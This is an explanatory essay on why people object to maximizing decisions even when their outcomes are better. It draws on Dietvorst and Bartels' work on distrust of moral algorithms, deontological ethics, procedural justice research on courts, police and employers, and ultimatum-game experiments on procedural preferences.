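# Why people object to maximizing decisions even when the outcomes are better

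## What is the objection to maximizing?

A decision maker maximizes by fixing an outcome in advance and then picking whichever option has the highest expected score on it. A hospital that schedules its operations to save the most lives is maximizing, and so is a card player who makes every move for the highest average winnings. The objection to maximizing is that a moral decision should be judged by how the decision maker reaches it and what he or she does to people in carrying it out, as well as by its result. Someone who cares about this may turn down a decision maker whose results are better. Philosophers have argued over versions of the objection since the eighteenth century, and psychologists have studied parts of it for decades. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, combined these parts to explain why people distrust algorithms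 with moral decisions.

### The maximizer's rule

Dietvorst and Bartels illustrate maximization with blackjack. A maximizing player looks at the known cards and then hits, stands, splits or doubles, whichever has the greatest expected earnings. Earnings are the player's objective, the thing a maximizer tries to increase. An objective can also be a weighted mix of several quantities, such as lives saved and money spent, with a fixed rate of exchange between them.

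Write A for the set of acts open to the decision maker. The rule is then:

choose the act a in A with the highest E( V(o) | a ), where E( V(o) | a ) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

Here a is an act and o is a possible outcome. V(o) is the outcome's score on the objective, and P(o | a) is its probability if the decision maker chooses a. The sum (Σ) of score times probability over all possible outcomes is the act's expected value. The act affects this total only by making outcomes more or less likely.

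McNaughton and Rawling's *Deontology* illustrates expected value with an example from the philosopher Donald Regan. One act has an even chance of producing 0 or 10 units of good, and another produces 9 for certain. The gamble has an expected value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the maximizer takes the sure 9, even if, unknown to anyone, the gamble would have produced 10.

V in the formula can measure anything, such as welfare, a company's profit, or the number of goats in Texas (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*). So maximization by itself is not a moral view, unlike consequentialism, which holds that only the value of an act's consequences makes it right or wrong. In utilitarianism, the best-known version of consequentialism, that value is total well-being.

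Most consequentialists offer their principle as a criterion for what makes an act right, not as a method for deciding, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Dietvorst and Bartels are therefore a little too quick to treat a maximizing algorithm as approaching moral trade-offs exactly as a consequentialist would. Jeremy Bentham, who devised a calculus of pleasures and pains, did not expect anyone to run it before every moral judgement. Similarly, total return makes an investment good, but an investor may do better by buying an index fund than by hunting for the highest return. A consequentialist who thinks that people miscalculate can therefore dislike maximizing as a procedure as much as anyone. Other people disagree with consequentialism itself when the theory approves of the act a maximizer would pick and they do not.

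Those other people often have a deontological rule in mind, which is a rule about acts themselves that does not depend only on their consequences, such as "Do not lie." McNaughton and Rawling add that deontologists forbid killing the innocent and torture, even in pursuit of good ends. Deontologists disagree about how strict the rules are. Kant held that one may not lie even to prevent a murder, while others allow breaking a rule when keeping it would mean catastrophe. On either view, a person must sometimes do less good than they could.

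### A clinic with three plans

Suppose a clinic can treat its patients under any of three plans. Two of the plans work only if the staff deceive one patient about her treatment.

| Plan | Patients saved | Deceives a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Honest 90 | 90 | No |
| Deceptive 95 | 95 | Yes |
| Deceptive 90 | 90 | Yes |

The maximizer's objective is to save as many patients as possible. For simplicity, each plan is certain to work. The maximizer picks Deceptive 95 because it saves the most patients, and is indifferent between Honest 90 and Deceptive 90 because both save 90.

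Choosing Deceptive 95 over Honest 90 is weak evidence that someone gives honesty no weight. Many people who care about honesty would tell one lie to save five more lives. They would regret the lie but say that the lives weighed more, and an observer could not tell them from a maximizer by that choice alone. Indifference between Honest 90 and Deceptive 90 is much stronger evidence. Anyone who gives honesty any weight would prefer Honest 90, because the lie saves no additional lives.

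The example supposes that the two plans tie after all their effects are counted, and a maximizer is still indifferent between them. A defender of maximizing may answer that lies do harm. The patient may find out, and then she and others will trust the clinic less, and some of them will stay away and die. The defender is right that such effects would break a tie, but the example already includes them.

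Frankena's *Ethics* presents two tests against act utilitarianism, the view that each act should produce the greatest balance of good over evil, and credits them to Joseph Butler and W. D. Ross. In the first test, two acts both come out at 100 units of good, but the first act involves a lie, a broken promise or an injustice. The act utilitarian must call them equally right, but Frankena thinks the first act is clearly wrong. In the second test, the first act comes out slightly ahead, so the act utilitarian must call it right and the other act wrong. Frankena finds both tests decisive, though he concedes that the second test does not strictly disprove the theory.

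In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) imagined that keeping a promise to one man would produce 1,000 units of good for him, while breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. He thought that only a much greater advantage would justify breaking the promise. For example, one should miss a trivial appointment if doing so would prevent a serious accident. Ross's position could therefore allow Deceptive 95, depending on how grave the lie is, but it rules out indifference between the two plans that save 90. He also objected that if the only duty is to produce the most good, it makes no difference whether the good goes to a stranger, a benefactor or the person who was promised it.

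### The argument in steps

Dietvorst and Bartels make their case in running prose. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. People judge a decision partly by its process, and not by its outcome alone.
2. A maximizer ranks options by expected outcome alone.
3. So whenever a route that people regard as forbidden scores higher than every permitted route, the maximizer takes it.
4. So people will object to the maximizer's decision, even when its result is better.

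Step 1 is a claim about psychology. Step 2 is true by definition, and step 3 follows from it, though this doesn't show how often such cases arise. The inference from step 1 to step 4 is weak. People who judge partly by process presumably also judge partly by results, so a large enough gain might persuade them. A person can dislike the lie in the clinic and still approve of the plan that saves 95. People will keep objecting despite a better result only if they give process more weight than the gain, or if they regard some acts as forbidden however large the gain.

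Dietvorst and Bartels discuss this only briefly. They cite research showing that people's satisfaction with an allocation often depends on the fairness of the process as well as on what they get, and infer that people find many acts unacceptable even if those acts lead to better outcomes. The fairness research alone doesn't support so strong a claim. Their evidence on protected values (values that people say they would not trade for any benefit) comes closer. They also argued for the last clause of step 4 without testing it. In the experiments that mentioned performance, participants read that the human and the algorithm did equally well.

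Another version of the conclusion, which assumes less, is that someone might object to putting a maximizer in charge of the clinic at all, even on days when it chooses the honest plan, because honesty played no part in the choice. This seems closer to what Dietvorst and Bartels have in mind when they write that maximizing algorithms are comparatively likely to break moral rules. Before a maximizer makes any particular decision, people can already worry about what it is liable to do.

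Dietvorst and Bartels limit the argument to morally relevant trade-offs, by which they mean decisions where one cannot have every good thing at once and where someone may suffer harm or lose resources, freedoms or rights. Nobody minds a blackjack player who maximizes, for example. The researchers expect people to object to a company that maximizes when it decides whether to spend 15 million dollars on a product change that would save three lives. They expect no objection if the change costs nothing, because every moral theory then recommends it.

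### One objective for every case

Dietvorst and Bartels give two grounds for the objection, and the clash with moral rules is the second. The first is that a maximizer applies the same objective to every case, while people tend to choose their aim to suit the case. The head of the clinic might want to save as many patients as possible during an epidemic, but in an ordinary week to treat whoever has waited longest. Dietvorst and Bartels cite research in which people's preferences vary so much between seemingly similar moral scenarios that, for many people, no single objective describes them. People also disagree about how to make such decisions. Dietvorst and Bartels therefore argue that people may object to a maximizer even when its objective is as noble as human welfare. They expect even more resistance when a company sets the objective and chooses profit or engagement.

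This is a complaint about what the maximizer aims at. Even someone who cares only about results could make it, since there are many kinds of results and the maximizer may be pursuing the wrong one for the occasion. In principle, it is also the easier of the two complaints to answer, because the definition allows for a combination of outcomes, and a long enough formula could give waiting time more weight in an ordinary week than in an epidemic. But somebody has to write that formula before the cases arrive, and people whose priorities shift in ways that are hard to describe or predict will not be much help.

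### Procedure, means and deliberation

"Process" in step 1 covers three different things. Dietvorst and Bartels group them together in a single paragraph, but they are worth separating.

*Procedure* is the way a decision maker reaches a decision: who gets a hearing, which rules apply, and whether they apply to everyone alike. If the clinic gives out its last beds without letting any patients make their case, its procedure is faulty, even if the beds go to the right people. Psychologists call fairness in procedure "procedural justice."

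*Means* are the acts by which a decision brings about its outcome. In the clinic example the means are the lie.

*Deliberation* is the reasoning that leads to the choice. Suppose the director of the clinic works out what a patient's life is worth in dollars, compares the figure with the price of the treatment, and decides to treat. Many people would find this calculation appalling, even though every patient had a hearing, nobody lied, and the patient lives. Weighing something sacred against something ordinary in this way is called a taboo trade-off.

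The numbered argument best fits objections to the means a maximizer uses. Lying sometimes produces a better outcome, and a maximizer will lie in those cases. The argument applies slightly differently to procedure. Hearing the patients takes time, and a maximizer will spend that time only if it raises the expected score, for instance because patients know things about their illness that the staff do not. If the score counts lives saved, a hearing that people value only because they are owed one does not raise it.

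The complaint about deliberation differs from the others because it does not depend on step 3, so it applies even if no forbidden act ever scores highest. A maximizer with both lives and money in its objective has to set a rate of exchange between them. It applies that rate in every decision that involves both, even when it does what everybody would have done. Someone who objects to this reasoning objects to the formula itself, so better behaviour from the maximizer would not answer the objection.

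### Objecting and being right to object

Experiments and surveys can test the descriptive claim that people object to maximizing, but no survey can settle the normative claim that they are right to object. The Transplant case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference. Five hospital patients will die unless each gets an organ. A sixth patient, in for routine tests, is a match for all of them. A doctor could secretly kill him and transplant his organs to save the five. Most people find this abominable. Some utilitarians reply that the killing would not be wrong in the case exactly as described, and that the revulsion is a poor guide because moral intuitions evolved to fit normal situations.

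These utilitarians accept that people object. They could agree with all four steps of the argument and add that the people in step 4 are mistaken. A deontologist would think the killing wrong even in a society that had got used to it. Specialists have not settled the normative question either. Dietvorst and Bartels report a reanalysis of survey data on 73 philosophy professors who specialize in ethics, in which 27% endorsed utilitarian principles, 37% deontology, 22% virtue ethics (which starts from good character) and 14% none of these.

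The descriptive claim still bears on the normative one if people's reactions count as evidence about right and wrong. Ross thought they do. He held that the main moral convictions of ordinary people are knowledge, which philosophy need not prove, and his case of the 1,001 units rests on what he and his readers actually think about it. McNaughton and Rawling report that many moral theorists also treat common-sense intuitions as a key source of evidence, while some consequentialists, the radical reformers, hold that common-sense morality is mistaken. For Ross, a widespread refusal to tell the clinic's lie would be some reason to think the lie wrong. A radical reformer would want to know where the refusal comes from before giving it any weight.

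## Do people judge a decision by the way it was reached?

Step 1 of the argument, that people judge a decision partly by its process, rests mainly on research into procedural justice. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1970s, usually by asking people such as litigants, suspects and employees who have lost their jobs how fairly they were treated. The research therefore covers procedure much better than it covers means or deliberation. Evidence that people resent a decision made without a hearing isn't enough to show that they would resent a lie that saves five lives.

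### Thibaut and Walker's trials

John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, compared two kinds of trial in laboratory experiments, which they reported in *Procedural Justice* (1975). In an adversary trial, a lawyer for each side presents the evidence and a judge or jury decides. In an inquisitorial trial, the judge or an investigator for the court gathers most of the evidence and does most of the questioning. Diamond and Zeisel (1977) reviewed the book for a law journal.

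People think a procedure is fairer if it lets them express their views and argue their case, even when they do badly out of it, according to Lind, Tyler and Huo's (1997) summary of early research. Psychologists call this the fair process effect. In one of these early experiments, participants stood accused of business espionage in a made-up case. The researchers led some to believe that they were guilty and others that they were innocent, and told the rest nothing. Each participant then went through an adversary or an inquisitorial trial. Either kind could end in a verdict of guilty or not guilty, so the researchers could separate reactions to the procedure from reactions to the result. Both participants and observers favoured the adversary trial.

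A later experiment by the same research group used a more personal charge. Lind, Kurtz and colleagues (1980), in *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts of Interest*, led 111 male students to believe they were accused of wrongdoing, though each knew he was innocent. The students considered the adversary trial fairer, and they considered the verdict fairer, more satisfying, more accurate and less biased when it followed that kind of trial. The accuracy rating is odd, because every student already knew the right answer, and a guilty verdict was equally wrong after either trial. Apparently the students' opinion of the procedure affected their opinion of the result.

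Thibaut and Walker explained such preferences by two kinds of control that disputants can have. *Process control* is influence over which evidence and arguments reach the decision maker, and *decision control* is influence over the decision itself. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the field's first three decades, sorts the main ways of settling a dispute by how much of each kind the disputants keep. People who bargain with each other keep both. In mediation they give up some process control but can still refuse a settlement. In an adversary trial they keep process control but give up decision control. They have neither before an all-powerful inquisitor. The students' preference for adversary trials suggested that people in a sharp conflict will let somebody else decide as long as they can put their own case.

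Thibaut and Walker tested whether people preferred adversary trials out of self-interest, since a person with a weak case has more use for a lawyer. They used the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance" about one's own advantages. Some students knew the evidence favoured them, some knew it favoured their opponent, and some did not know which side they would be on. According to LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976), in *Procedure*, all three groups ranked the adversary trial first out of five procedures. Self-interest did have some effect. Compared with students who had strong evidence, those with weak evidence liked adversary trials and bargaining more and the inquisitorial procedure less.

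The preference did not depend on growing up with adversary trials either. Students in France and Germany, which do not use adversary trials, preferred them as much as students in England and the United States did. MacCoun reports that people in Asian countries divide their support between adversary trials and mediation.

Thibaut and Walker also tested how people responded to three features of the adversary trial: there are two lawyers rather than one, each lawyer serves a client rather than the court, and the client chooses the lawyer. Adding any of these features increased participants' satisfaction equally, while observers cared only about having two lawyers. People who only hear about a decision are in the observers' position, so studies of litigants may overstate how much procedure matters to the public. The researchers also expected a trial to seem less just with an interfering judge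 than with a passive one, but found no difference.

Diamond and Zeisel admired the experiments but distrusted the conclusion that the Anglo-American system is superior. In real European courts, lawyers on both sides propose evidence and can question witnesses after the judge has finished. Diamond and Zeisel thought the inquisitorial trials in the laboratory were sometimes only parodies of this. They also doubted that college students could represent adults in general. The first objection does little to weaken step 1, which requires only that some differences in procedure change people's judgements, not that one legal system is better. The second was more serious, and answering it took research outside the laboratory.

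### What makes a procedure fair

Being heard is one part of a fair procedure. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal and his colleagues proposed a longer list in 1980, which Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, summarize. On Leventhal's account, people consider a procedure fair if those in charge:

- apply it consistently
- keep their own interests out of it
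- use accurate information
- give people a chance to have the decision corrected
- represent the interests of everyone concerned
- follow moral and ethical standards

Later researchers added how officials treat people, such as whether they explain the decision properly and show respect to those affected. In a paper for the American Judges Association, reprinted in Court Review's *Special Issue on Procedural Fairness* (2008), two judges give a shorter list from the psychologist Tom Tyler: voice, neutrality, respectful treatment and authorities whose motives people can trust. Some of these concerns appear early in life. MacCoun describes an experiment in which American first graders disapproved of a mother who punished her child for a broken vase without first asking a witness.

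A maximizer passes some of these tests. Suppose the director of the clinic in the earlier example maximizes the number of patients saved. She applies the same rule to everybody, keeps her own interests out of it, and has good reason to collect accurate information, because mistakes lead to deaths. She represents every patient's interests in that each life counts in her total, though she may not let any patient speak. She will allow appeals only if they save enough lives to be worth the time. She breaks the last of Leventhal's criteria when she adopts the plan that requires deceiving a patient. Still, even someone who judges decisions largely by procedure might prefer her to a director who is courteous but plays favourites.

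### Why people want to be heard

Thibaut and Walker thought that people care about procedures because fair procedures lead to fair outcomes. On this instrumental explanation, people want to put their case because they expect a better result if they do. If they had no other reason, step 1 would be true only in a weak sense. People would value a hearing much as they value a competent lawyer, and they would have no complaint if someone could guarantee them a better result without a hearing.

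Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested whether having a say makes a procedure seem fairer even when it cannot affect the decision. An experimenter set a goal for students to work towards. Some students gave their opinion before the goal was set, some gave it only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and some had no say. Students who spoke afterwards thought the procedure fairer than students who had no say, and those who spoke beforehand thought it fairer still. The instrumental explanation fits the added benefit of speaking beforehand, but it doesn't explain why speaking afterwards helped, since those students had no influence over the goal.

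Tyler and the psychologist Allan Lind offered a relational explanation instead. People depend on groups that can neglect or exclude them, so they look for signs of where they stand. When an official listens politely, they take it as a sign that they are respected members of the group, which matters to them whatever the official decides. MacCoun cites a range of findings that fit this explanation. Procedure affects people more when they identify strongly with the group, when they have a strong need to belong, and when the official belongs to their own group. It has less effect on members of a minority who identify strongly with the minority and only weakly with the wider society. These differences would be hard to explain if people wanted a hearing only to improve their result.

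The instrumental explanation could still hold if people are thinking further ahead. Brockner and Wiesenfeld point out that procedures tend to last, so an employee who loses a decision today but has a say in how the company makes decisions can expect to do better later. This is plausible for employees, but less so for students in a laboratory who may never see the experimenter again. Both the instrumental and the relational motives are probably at work, as the difference between speaking in time and speaking too late suggests. The stronger sense of step 1 requires only the relational motive.

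MacCoun stresses an unpleasant implication of the relational explanation. If a hearing pleases people even when it cannot affect the decision, a manager who has already made up his mind can gain goodwill by holding one. People's satisfaction with a procedure is therefore poor evidence that the procedure was fair, though it is good evidence that they care about procedure.

### Courts, police and employers

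Tyler took the research out of the laboratory by interviewing people about their own dealings with the law. Tyler (1984), in *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience*, found that once he accounted for how fair defendants thought their case had been, the outcome explained nothing more about their attitudes to courts and judges. "Fair" here covered both the outcome and the procedure, so the finding does not show that procedure matters more than outcome, though people often cite it that way. When he asked how satisfied defendants were with the outcome itself, the outcome's fairness predicted their answers and the procedure's fairness did not. Tyler (1988), in *What is Procedural Justice?*, then asked 652 citizens who had recently dealt with the police or the courts what they considered a fair process.

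Brockner and Wiesenfeld also report, across several studies, that the fairness of the outcome matters more to people's satisfaction with a result, while the fairness of the procedure matters more to their opinion of the institution behind it. This best fits the more cautious version of the objection to maximizers, which is an objection to putting one in charge at all.

Tyler and Yuen Huo (2002) surveyed Californians to measure their reactions to police and courts. MacCoun reports the results as standardized path coefficients, which estimate how closely two things are linked when the other measured factors stay the same. A coefficient of zero would mean no link.

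| What people thought of the encounter | Link with accepting the decision | Link with complying |
|---|---|---|
| The authority was trustworthy | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| The authority treated them fairly | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| The outcome was fair | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Trust and fair treatment correlated with acceptance much more strongly than a fair outcome did. All three correlated only weakly with compliance, which Tyler and Huo explain by noting that people can also comply out of fear of punishment.

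Surveys like this can't settle what causes what. Someone who already respects the police may remember a traffic stop as fair because of that respect. Tyler interviewed the same Chicago residents twice. Their opinion of police and courts at the first interview was a better predictor of their later obedience to the law than their early obedience was of their later opinion. This is some evidence that perceived fairness comes first, though MacCoun warns that unreliable measurement can produce misleading results even in studies of this design. He thinks fairness and legitimacy almost certainly strengthen each other. Experiments that varied the procedure in imaginary tax and malpractice cases support the view that procedure affects whether people intend to comply.

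Evidence also comes from how people act. Lind and three colleagues studied litigants in nine American states who could accept an arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. Acceptance was more strongly associated with the perceived fairness of the procedure (a coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). In another survey, of 996 people who had been fired or laid off, how the employer treated them during the dismissal was the strongest predictor of who filed a lawsuit, stronger than the amount of money they could expect to win.

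Something similar happened in New Jersey in the 1980s. To relieve its crowded courts, the state sent motor accident claims worth up to $15,000 to arbitration, a quick and informal hearing whose result the parties could reject. Officials expected cases to finish sooner, but they took longer because many people who would once have settled privately now waited for a hearing. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases. When MacCoun and colleagues surveyed the litigants, the most common reason for going to a hearing was to tell their side of the story, ahead of winning or saving money. The litigants may have had other motives that were less flattering to report, such as hoping for a larger sum than the insurer had offered, but they were making real choices about their own cases rather than playing an assigned role.

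Three meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) appeared in 2001. One found a correlation of 0.64 between people's ratings of procedural fairness and outcome fairness, so people who think well of one usually think well of the other. The other two found that each kind of fairness still has its own effect on attitudes and behaviour. One of those two covered 190 studies and, after its authors corrected a statistical error, showed no significant difference between laboratory and field studies. This largely answers Diamond and Zeisel's worry about students.

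### Procedure matters most when the outcome is bad

Brockner and Wiesenfeld argue that procedure and outcome interact. Across 45 independent samples, a fair procedure usually made a large difference to people who got a bad outcome and a smaller difference to people who got a good one.

| | Bad outcome for the person judging | Good outcome for the person judging |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair procedure | Very negative reaction | Fairly positive reaction |
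| Fair procedure | Fairly positive reaction | Positive reaction |

The combination of an unfair procedure and a bad outcome stands out from the others. Jerald Greenberg (1993) created this combination in an experiment with 102 students who did clerical work for pay. He underpaid some of them and varied both whether the method for working out their pay was sound and how considerately the experimenter treated them. He then measured how much money they stole. The students stole most when unfair pay came with unfair treatment.

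The same pattern appears in less dramatic settings. When a company banned smoking at work, a thorough and considerate explanation increased acceptance of the ban more among heavy smokers than among light smokers. Among authors who had submitted papers to the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, a good explanation made more difference to those the editors had rejected than to those they had invited to revise. One account, by the psychologist Robert Folger, is that people feel resentment when they can easily imagine having done better and nothing about the procedure justifies the result they got. On this account, a fair procedure reduces resentment by justifying a bad result, and it matters less after a good result because there is little to resent.

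Brockner and Wiesenfeld counted results instead of pooling them because the studies measured things as different as theft and loyalty to an employer, so there is no single figure for the size of the effect. Several studies, including one of Thibaut and Walker's own, found no such interaction. The pattern also tends to reverse when people rate themselves. In a study of students who had just received exam marks, for example, self-esteem did not follow the usual pattern, which makes sense because a student who fails a fair exam has nobody else to blame.

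This research supports step 1 but casts doubt on step 4, the claim that people will object to a maximizer even when its result is better. Procedure is likely to matter least to people who benefit from the better result. For example, a patient whom the clinic saves may care little how the director chose the plan.

But a maximizer chooses the plan with the highest total benefit, which may leave some people worse off than another plan would. If those people also had no hearing, Brockner and Wiesenfeld's evidence suggests they will object strongly. The table does not cover someone with no personal stake who hears that the clinic saved 95 patients instead of 90, because "good" and "bad" there mean good and bad for the person judging.

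### When the outcome is hard to judge

Lind and the psychologist Kees van den Bos give another reason for caution. Their fairness heuristic theory, one of the accounts that Cropanzano and colleagues (2001) review, starts from the fact that people often cannot tell whether an outcome is fair. An employee who receives a 3% rise may not know what her colleagues received, but she does know whether her manager listened to her, so she uses that to judge whether the rise is fair. The theory implies that she would rely on the procedure less if she could see everyone's pay.

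If the theory is right, much of the fair process effect comes from people using the process to guess about the outcome. Step 1 would still hold in ordinary life, where people seldom know how good a decision was. But it would be weaker when everybody knows that the maximizer's result is better, which is the case the objection to maximizing relies on.

The evidence so far is more mixed than that. The 111 students in the 1980 experiment knew the right verdict, and the procedure still affected their judgement of it. The students who spoke too late also knew their goal before they spoke. Van den Bos and Jan-Willem van Prooijen found in two experiments that being denied a voice bothered people most when a different result had come close to happening. This suggests people were thinking about what their words might have changed, which fits the instrumental explanation at least as well. Procedure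 seems both to serve as a clue to the outcome and to matter for its own sake, but nobody has established how much each contributes.

### Those who decide and those who live with the decision

Most research on procedural justice has studied the views of people affected by decisions. By 1976, LaTour and colleagues had noticed that people acting as judges or arbitrators cared more than disputants about controlling the decision, and less about who controlled the presentation of evidence.

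Later psychologists found a larger difference, in experiments that an article in Court Review's special issue summarizes. They gave state judges a made-up appeal by an airline passenger whose luggage federal agents had searched after a machine detected stress in his voice. The agents were either polite and let him explain himself, or rude and did not. In some versions hijackings were common and the agents found a pistol. In others hijackings were rare and they found one marijuana cigarette or some stolen credit cards. The judges were more inclined to uphold the conviction when the search had done more good, but the agents' behavior made no detectable difference to their decision.

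Judges are older than students and used to authority, so their age or temperament might explain this. The psychologists therefore randomly assigned students to imagine themselves as either the authority or the subordinate in a search of a student's room. Those in the authority's role gave more weight to what the search found (cocaine in one version, burning incense in another), while those in the subordinate's role gave more weight to how it was done. Restaurant managers and employees in New York differed in a similar way about a plan to prevent hepatitis by having someone watch employees wash their hands. The employees' view of the plan's fairness depended on whether they found it respectful, but the managers' did not.

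In a further experiment, people who imagined running a company were more concerned than its employees with protecting the company, and this appeared to be one reason they cared less about giving employees a say. The managers in the restaurant study also had a simpler reason, since the proposed handwashing checks would not apply to them. The experiments do not show how much of the difference comes from having power over a decision and how much from being safe from its effects.

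Step 1 therefore describes the people affected by a decision better than it describes those in charge. A director who maximizes may believe she has treated everyone fairly, because she judges fairness largely by results, and be surprised when her patients disagree. The same person can also judge by procedure as a patient and by outcome as a director, which makes it harder to generalize about what "people" think.

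### Strong moral convictions

People with strong moral convictions about an outcome can stop caring about procedure altogether. The psychologist Linda Skitka calls such a conviction, such as the belief that the innocent should go free, a moral mandate. In an experiment that MacCoun describes, Skitka and David Houston (2001) asked people to evaluate a verdict. The fairness of the trial affected their judgment when the case was ambiguous, but when they had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they considered a conviction unfair however fair the trial had been. In a later study, Skitka found that deeply held moral beliefs predicted better than procedural fairness whether people would accept Supreme Court or legislative decisions that threatened those beliefs.

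Fairness heuristic theory would also predict the result in the ambiguous case, since people who have evidence of innocence can judge the verdict directly. The experiment does not show whether their moral conviction or their knowledge made the trial irrelevant. The result also fits poorly with the 1980 experiment, in which students knew they were innocent and still responded to the kind of trial they had. MacCoun raises a similar puzzle about real litigants. They must feel at least as strongly about winning their own case as other people feel about an abstract principle, yet they care how the court treats them whether they win or lose. He concludes that the limits of Skitka's effect are still unclear.

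If the effect is real, it weakens step 1 for moral decisions in particular, which are the ones the objection to maximizing concerns. Someone who is certain that the clinic must save as many patients as it can may not care whether the director consulted anybody. Strong convictions can also be about acts rather than outcomes. For example, a fair hearing beforehand would be unlikely to make a lie to a patient acceptable to someone who is certain that doctors must never deceive patients.

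## Will people give up a better result for a better process?

The research on courts and employers doesn't show how much people would give up for a better process, because someone can call a procedure unfair on a questionnaire without being willing to lose anything over it. Economists and psychologists have tested this with experiments in which participants choose between more money and a better process. Many participants give up a little money for the better process, but few give up a lot.

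### The ultimatum game

Much of this research uses the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, say $10, with another player, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares, and otherwise neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single cent, and a proposer who expected this would offer no more.

Real responders are more selective. *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, from CORE Econ's free economics textbook, reports that around 90% of Kenyan farmers and American students accepted an offer of 40% of the money, but nobody in either group accepted an offer of zero.

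Rejecting a positive offer leaves both players poorer, so it is a clear case of turning down a better result. But the responder may be objecting to the outcome rather than the process, because they dislike ending up with less than the other player. To separate these two motives, researchers keep the offer the same and change how it comes about.

### The same offer from a person and from chance

Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, asked participants for the smallest share of $10 they would accept. She told some that another participant would choose the offer and keep the rest, and others that a random device would choose it. The average minimum was about $2.90 in the first case and about $1.20 in the second. Someone with these minimums would refuse $2 from a self-interested person but accept it from a random device.

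Participants still had a minimum offer they would accept when offers were set by chance, so some of them disliked the unequal split itself. In *When Fairness Matters*, Harvey, Nickerson and Wozniak (2023) found the same in an ultimatum game with Black and White Americans. Responders were more likely to reject unequal offers whether a person had made them intentionally or a lottery had assigned them.

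Blount's comparison fits a company that maximizes its own profit better than it fits the clinic director, who keeps nothing for herself. But in another version of Blount's study, a third person with no stake in the money chose the split. The average minimum participants would accept was then between those in the other two versions, so they demanded more when a person chose than when chance did, even if that person had nothing to gain.

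### The same offer with different alternatives

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) compared four games in which a proposer could suggest keeping 8 units of money and giving the responder 2. The games differed only in the other offer the proposer could make.

| The proposer's alternative (proposer's share–responder's share) | Responders who rejected the 8–2 split |
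|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | 27% |
| None (8–2 was the only possible offer) | 18% |
| 10–0 | 9% |

Responders rejected an 8–2 split about five times as often when the proposer had passed up an equal split as when the proposer's only alternative was to keep everything. The same offer looks greedy in the first case and almost kind in the second.

A theory based on final payoffs alone can't explain this pattern. Under such a theory, the responder chooses between accepting, which gives her 2 and the proposer 8, and rejecting, which gives both nothing. The alternative that the proposer turned down doesn't change either result, so it can't affect her choice, and if she rejects the split in one game, she should reject it in all four.

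This is still true if she cares about equality. In a well-known model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a player who ends up behind values the result at

own payoff − α × (other player's payoff − own payoff)

where α measures how much she minds being behind. Accepting the 8–2 split is worth 2 − 6α to her, and rejecting it is worth 0. She therefore rejects it if α is greater than 1/3. Some people have a higher α than others, which would explain why some reject the split and others don't, but the share who reject it should be the same in every row of the table.

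The third row shows that final payoffs matter too. The proposer there had no choice, so responders had no reason to blame him, but 18% still rejected the split. Falk and colleagues conclude that the models consistent with their results are those in which players care about both the distribution of money and the other player's intentions.

### Fair and biased lotteries

People who can't divide something equally often toss a coin for it. *Fair Procedures* (Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, 2005) tested whether a fair lottery is as acceptable as an equal split. In one game, a player could propose an outcome that favoured one side, and the other player could accept or reject it. Adding a fair lottery to the possible proposals affected acceptances and rejections in much the same way as adding an equal split did.

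In another game, a random draw picked the offer. Bolton and colleagues found that responders were more willing to accept an unequal result when the draw was unbiased than when it was weighted towards one side. The responder got the same money in both cases and no greedy proposer had chosen the offer, so the only difference was her chances before the draw.

However, people's chances are also a kind of outcome. Suppose a draw will give one player 8 and the other 2. If each player has an even chance of the larger share, each can expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. If one player has only a 10% chance of it, that player can expect 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6. Someone may therefore prefer the unbiased draw because it equalizes expected payoffs, and a maximizer could include that equality in its objective without giving any weight to process.

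### Procedures that lead to the same result

Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen (2019), in *Purely procedural preferences*, point out that this problem affects most earlier experiments on procedural fairness. They tried to design procedures that differed in nothing but the players' rights. The proposer could either split 6 euros equally or keep a tenth and give the responder the rest, so the responder never got the smaller share. The researchers used three procedures:

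- In the *ultimatum game*, the responder sees the proposal and can veto it, leaving both with nothing.
- In the *yes-no game*, the responder has the same veto but must use it without seeing the proposal.
- In the *dictator game*, the responder can voice agreement or disagreement, but the proposal takes effect regardless.

Participants made their choices in every role, stated what they expected the other player to do, and then chose between the ultimatum game and one of the other two. The researchers looked at those whose choices and expectations implied the same result under both procedures. These participants had no financial reason to prefer either procedure, but they were willing to pay to get the one they preferred.

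Participants did not always pay for more rights. Their most common preference was for the yes-no game or the dictator game over a coin toss between that game and the ultimatum game. These preferences were related to how simple or efficient they thought each procedure was. Chlaß and colleagues suggest that people will give up a veto if they expect it to make no difference and can still voice their opinion.

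The researchers also tested participants' moral reasoning. Those who tended to justify moral judgements by appealing to equal rights were more likely to prefer either the yes-no game or the ultimatum game to a coin toss between the two. The yes-no game gives both players a say, and the ultimatum game also lets both see what has happened. This pattern makes it less likely that participants chose at random or misunderstood the games. The experiment is good evidence that some people value procedure apart from its results, but because the results were equal, it can't show how much worse a result they would accept.

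### Procedural utility

In 2004 the economists Bruno Frey, Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer proposed the term *procedural utility* for the well-being people get from a process itself, apart from its outcome. In their view, having a choice adds to well-being because people need to feel they direct their own lives. A shopkeeper who earns the same as an employee may be happier because nobody tells her what to do.

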